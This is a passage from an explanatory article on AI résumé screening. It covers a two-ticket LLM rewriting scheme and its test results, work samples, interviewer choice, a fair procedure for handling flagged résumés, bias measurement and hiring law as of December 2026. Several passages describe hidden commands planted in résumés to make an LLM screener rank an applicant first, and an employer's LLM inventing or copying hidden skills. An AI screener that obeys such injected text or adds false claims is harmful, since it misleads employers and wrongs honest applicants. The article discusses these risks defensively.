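| Planner with the weak LLM | 20% | 60% |
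| Gap | 40 points | 20 points |

With two tickets, the planner who uses the strong LLM fails only if both rewrites fail, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. In general, if a rewrite passes with probability *p* from the strong LLM, *u* from the weak one and *h* from the employer's, the gap in pass rates shrinks from *p* − *u* to (*p* − *u*)(1 − *h*).

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the second ticket never widens the gap between equally qualified applicants and never lowers the share of qualified people who get in. They assume that rewriting changes a résumé's style but not its facts, and that for any résumé, a better LLM is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given standard. Applicants submit whichever of their versions would score higher.

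The proof also assumes that the employer refuses to accept anyone unqualified, and that the same cutoff keeps unqualified applicants out with one ticket or two. The second assumption is certain to hold if the employer's LLM is no stronger than the best one applicants use. A stronger LLM might lift unqualified applicants over the cutoff, and the employer would then have to raise it.

Cohen and colleagues also consider giving every applicant many tickets by repeating the rewriting. They prove that the result eventually stops depending on which LLM an applicant had, if the employer's LLM is at least as strong as any applicant's. The safest way to satisfy both conditions is to use the same LLM as the best-equipped applicants.

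The test of the two-ticket scheme used 520 real résumés from the technology sector, half from project managers and half from designers. The employer and a randomly chosen half of the applicants could use GPT-4o. The other applicants had a weaker LLM or none.

| LLM available to the disadvantaged half | Job | Qualified people accepted, with one ticket and with two | Gap between the halves, with one ticket and with two |
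|---|---|---|---|
| None | Project manager | 11%, then 14% | 10 points, then 5 |
| None | Designer | 22%, then 38% | 27 points, then 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Project manager | 9%, then 11% | 9 points, then 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Designer | 26%, then 30% | 15 points, then 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Project manager | 12%, then 13% | 4 points, then 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Designer | 33%, then 36% | None, then 1 |

The scheme helped most when the disadvantaged half of applicants had no LLM. It made little difference when they had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time and is probably closer to what most applicants have now. Even in the best case, the screener rejected 62% of the qualified applicants. The screener scored résumés by how closely their wording matched the job posting, so the results may not apply to LLM screeners. They also may not apply to choices between more similar candidates, because "qualified" meant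 only that the résumé came from the right occupation.

The greatest danger is that the employer's LLM will invent something. Cohen and colleagues told their LLMs not to add facts and found no inventions in the subset of rewrites they inspected. If the logistics company's LLM added demand forecasting to the planner's résumé, the company would have a false claim that the planner never made or saw. Interviewers should therefore work from the applicant's own version. The company would also have to remove hidden text before rewriting, because its LLM might follow a hidden command or copy hidden skills into the visible text.

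The scheme is unsuitable when the employer wants to assess the applicant's writing. If the screener scores its own model's prose higher, the scheme addresses only the effects of that bias, and the employer should reduce the bias directly.

### Changing the test

None of these defenses stops an applicant from inventing experience in the visible text of an application, but a work sample might. The logistics company could give the planner an hour to draw up a warehouse rota with two people off sick, then ask the planner to explain it. Someone who had invented six years of scheduling experience would probably struggle, but someone who had done the work and always called it "rota planning" would be at no disadvantage. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, applicants have a reason to learn the skill if faking it takes as much effort as learning it.

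A take-home exercise is much weaker, because an LLM can do it. The company could supervise the exercise, or discuss the answer with the applicant afterwards if employees would normally use an LLM for such work. Long tests also drive good applicants away and are hardest on those with little free time, so it makes sense to keep them short and give them only to applicants with a realistic chance. The dual-track rule saves some people this effort by accepting strong credentials instead of a report.

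Checking claims takes little work if the company waits until it has a shortlist. With 1,000 applicants and ten interview slots, it could check one important claim for each of the ten finalists. If two claims prove false, the next two applicants can take those finalists' slots, as long as the company hasn't already rejected them.

A check can fail even when the applicant told the truth. The hospital's records might call the planner a "ward administrator", and another applicant's former employer might have closed. The company should ask for other evidence, such as an old rota with the names removed or a reference from a colleague, before it concludes a claim is false.

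Telling applicants what the screener assesses costs the company even less. It could say that the screener scores only visible text, and that ticking "SQL" on the form means being able to write a query without help. Applicants would have less reason to list skills in hidden text or guess what "SQL" means. Correcting their beliefs about AI can also change how they describe themselves. Disclosure works best for criteria that are hard to fake, unlike the SQL box, which applicants can tick even if they can't write a query.

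### When the choice of interviewer becomes a signal

An employer could also let applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer. However, Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research in which the choice itself affected how an employer would judge applicants. Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants tend to choose the interviewer they expect to show them at their best, so their choice gives the employer a clue to their strengths.

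The researchers used the data to model three situations. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer loses, because it hires more people, including more weak ones. If the employer uses the choice without applicants knowing, it hires more accurately, which benefits strong applicants and harms weak ones. If both sides know the choice counts, the employer and strong applicants gain slightly, and weak applicants still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

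Choosing an interviewer is strategic adaptation, but it isn't deceptive, and the choice may have nothing to do with ability. Someone might ask for a human because speech software transcribes their stammer badly, and an employer that took the request as a sign of weakness would misjudge them. If the company offers a human alternative for such reasons, it should hide the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision. Judging by the model, hiding it would lead to some weaker hires.

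In the researchers' simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results. These gains and losses depend on the model as well as the experiment, and they may not extend from customer service to other work. They are still a good reason not to assume that more choice helps everyone.

### What should happen before an accusation counts

Some cases may still call for an accusation. A hidden command to rank someone first has no honest purpose, and the company may not want to hire whoever wrote it, but the file doesn't show who that was.

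Suppose the company's detector finds hidden text in the planner's résumé, and the planner doesn't know about it because it came with a template. A fair procedure could work like this:

1. The company scores the visible text immediately, so the planner doesn't lose their place while it investigates.
2. A person compares the hidden text with the page and decides whether it looks deliberate. This reviewer needs the evidence and enough time to look at it, because a manager who sees only a red label may just approve the rejection.
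3. If it does look deliberate, the company tells the planner what it found and where, and asks for an explanation.
4. Someone other than the original reviewer considers the answer before the company rejects the planner for dishonesty.
5. The company records the result, including whether the flag was wrong.

Barach also recommends sending flagged résumés to human reviewers instead of rejecting them, because unusual formatting often depends on the tools and templates an applicant has. The notice has to be specific for the same reason. A message that an application "failed a security check" is useless to somebody who can't see what caused the problem. The planner also shouldn't have to disclose a disability to explain what was flagged, so "my writing software added that" should be enough for the company to look into the software.

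Hidden text that copies the company's own posting is stronger evidence than the flag alone, because it can't have come from an old template, though a résumé service might have added it. In other cases, a guilty applicant could blame a template and get away with it. The company can tolerate this because it has already ignored the hidden text, so the applicant gains nothing from it.

Reviewing each flag is manageable when flags are rare. At the hireEZ rate of about 1%, 10,000 applications would produce roughly 100 flags, which would take about 17 hours to review at ten minutes each. This would be impractical for AI-written prose, since the detector in the earlier example flagged 645 of 1,000 applicants.

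### A filter that flags one group three times as often

A record of errors can reveal problems that the usual US test for discrimination misses. Suppose the company rejects everyone its detector flags and has 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rejected | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |
| Passed | 980 (98%) | 940 (94%) |

Under the *four-fifths rule* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US agencies generally suspect a problem if one racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Group B's pass rate of 94% is about 96% of group A's 98%, so the filter satisfies the rule even though it rejects people in group B three times as often as people in group A.

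The rule misses this because it compares pass rates, and the filter passes nearly everyone. Group B's pass rate could fall to 78.4% before the filter broke the rule, and the filter would then be rejecting 21.6% of group B, nearly 11 times the rate for group A. A pass-rate ratio above 80% doesn't prove that a filter is fair. With this many applicants, the gap between rejection rates of 2% and 6% is far too large to be chance.

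Even the flag rates don't show how often the filter wrongly flags honest applicants. If 10 applicants in each group hid text and the filter caught them all, it wrongly flagged 10 people in group A and 50 in group B, so honest applicants in group B were five times as likely to be falsely accused. If 50 people in group B had hidden text and the filter had caught them all, the same flag rates would mean 10 false accusations in each group.

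The company therefore needs to check whether its flags are correct and compare how often honest people in each group get flagged. It should also check a sample of unflagged résumés, because a detector could miss more manipulation in one group than in the other. A small employer may have too few cases to learn much, but the detector's vendor could combine results from many employers.

### The law in December 2026

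The future of the four-fifths rule is uncertain. It is part of federal guidelines on *disparate impact*, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains.

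The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but by early December there was no sign that the agency had finished. The EEOC had already deleted its guidance on AI hiring tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

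By contrast, New York and New Jersey have created their own protections against disparate impact, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026. An employer there would have trouble blaming its detector for a discriminatory rejection.

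New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to applicants. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, though a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement. The law doesn't mention anti-manipulation filters. A filter that rejects applicants on its own might count as an automated hiring tool, but the required audit compares groups' selection rates or scores, so the filter in the example would get a reassuring 96%. The law doesn't require employers to count false accusations or let applicants respond to them.

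The EU AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which probably covers a filter that rejects suspected cheats. It requires such systems to have human oversight and to resist inputs designed to cause mistakes, which gives employers and suppliers a reason to defend against hidden commands. It has no specific procedure for applicants whom a filter wrongly flags as cheats. An amendment has postponed the duties for recruitment systems until December 2027. Until then, applicants depend mainly on the EU data protection rules described earlier.

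In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI discriminates by race, age and disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, which supplies hiring software to employers, and was turned down every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed him to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had argued that its software couldn't reject people automatically. The court replied that the claim concerned taking part in the decision, which is "broader than auto-rejections".

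In June 2026 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* let claims under California law proceed, including on the basis that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that the judge also allowed allegations that hiring tools can use signs such as medical leave to infer that someone is ill. In July the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that applicants cannot bring such claims.

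The reasoning in the Workday case could matter for filters that detect manipulation, although the case concerns tools that match applicants to jobs, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated. An applicant might argue that a filter takes part in the decision even if it only moves flagged résumés to the bottom of a list. If the filter flags traces of software that disabled people use, the applicant might also argue that it treats those traces as a sign of disability. Neither argument has yet succeeded against a filter of this kind.

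In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group suing it for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The court will hear the request on March 9, 2027. An applicant rejected by a secret filter would have the same difficulty, because they would have to show that the filter had flagged them before they could argue that the flag was unfair.
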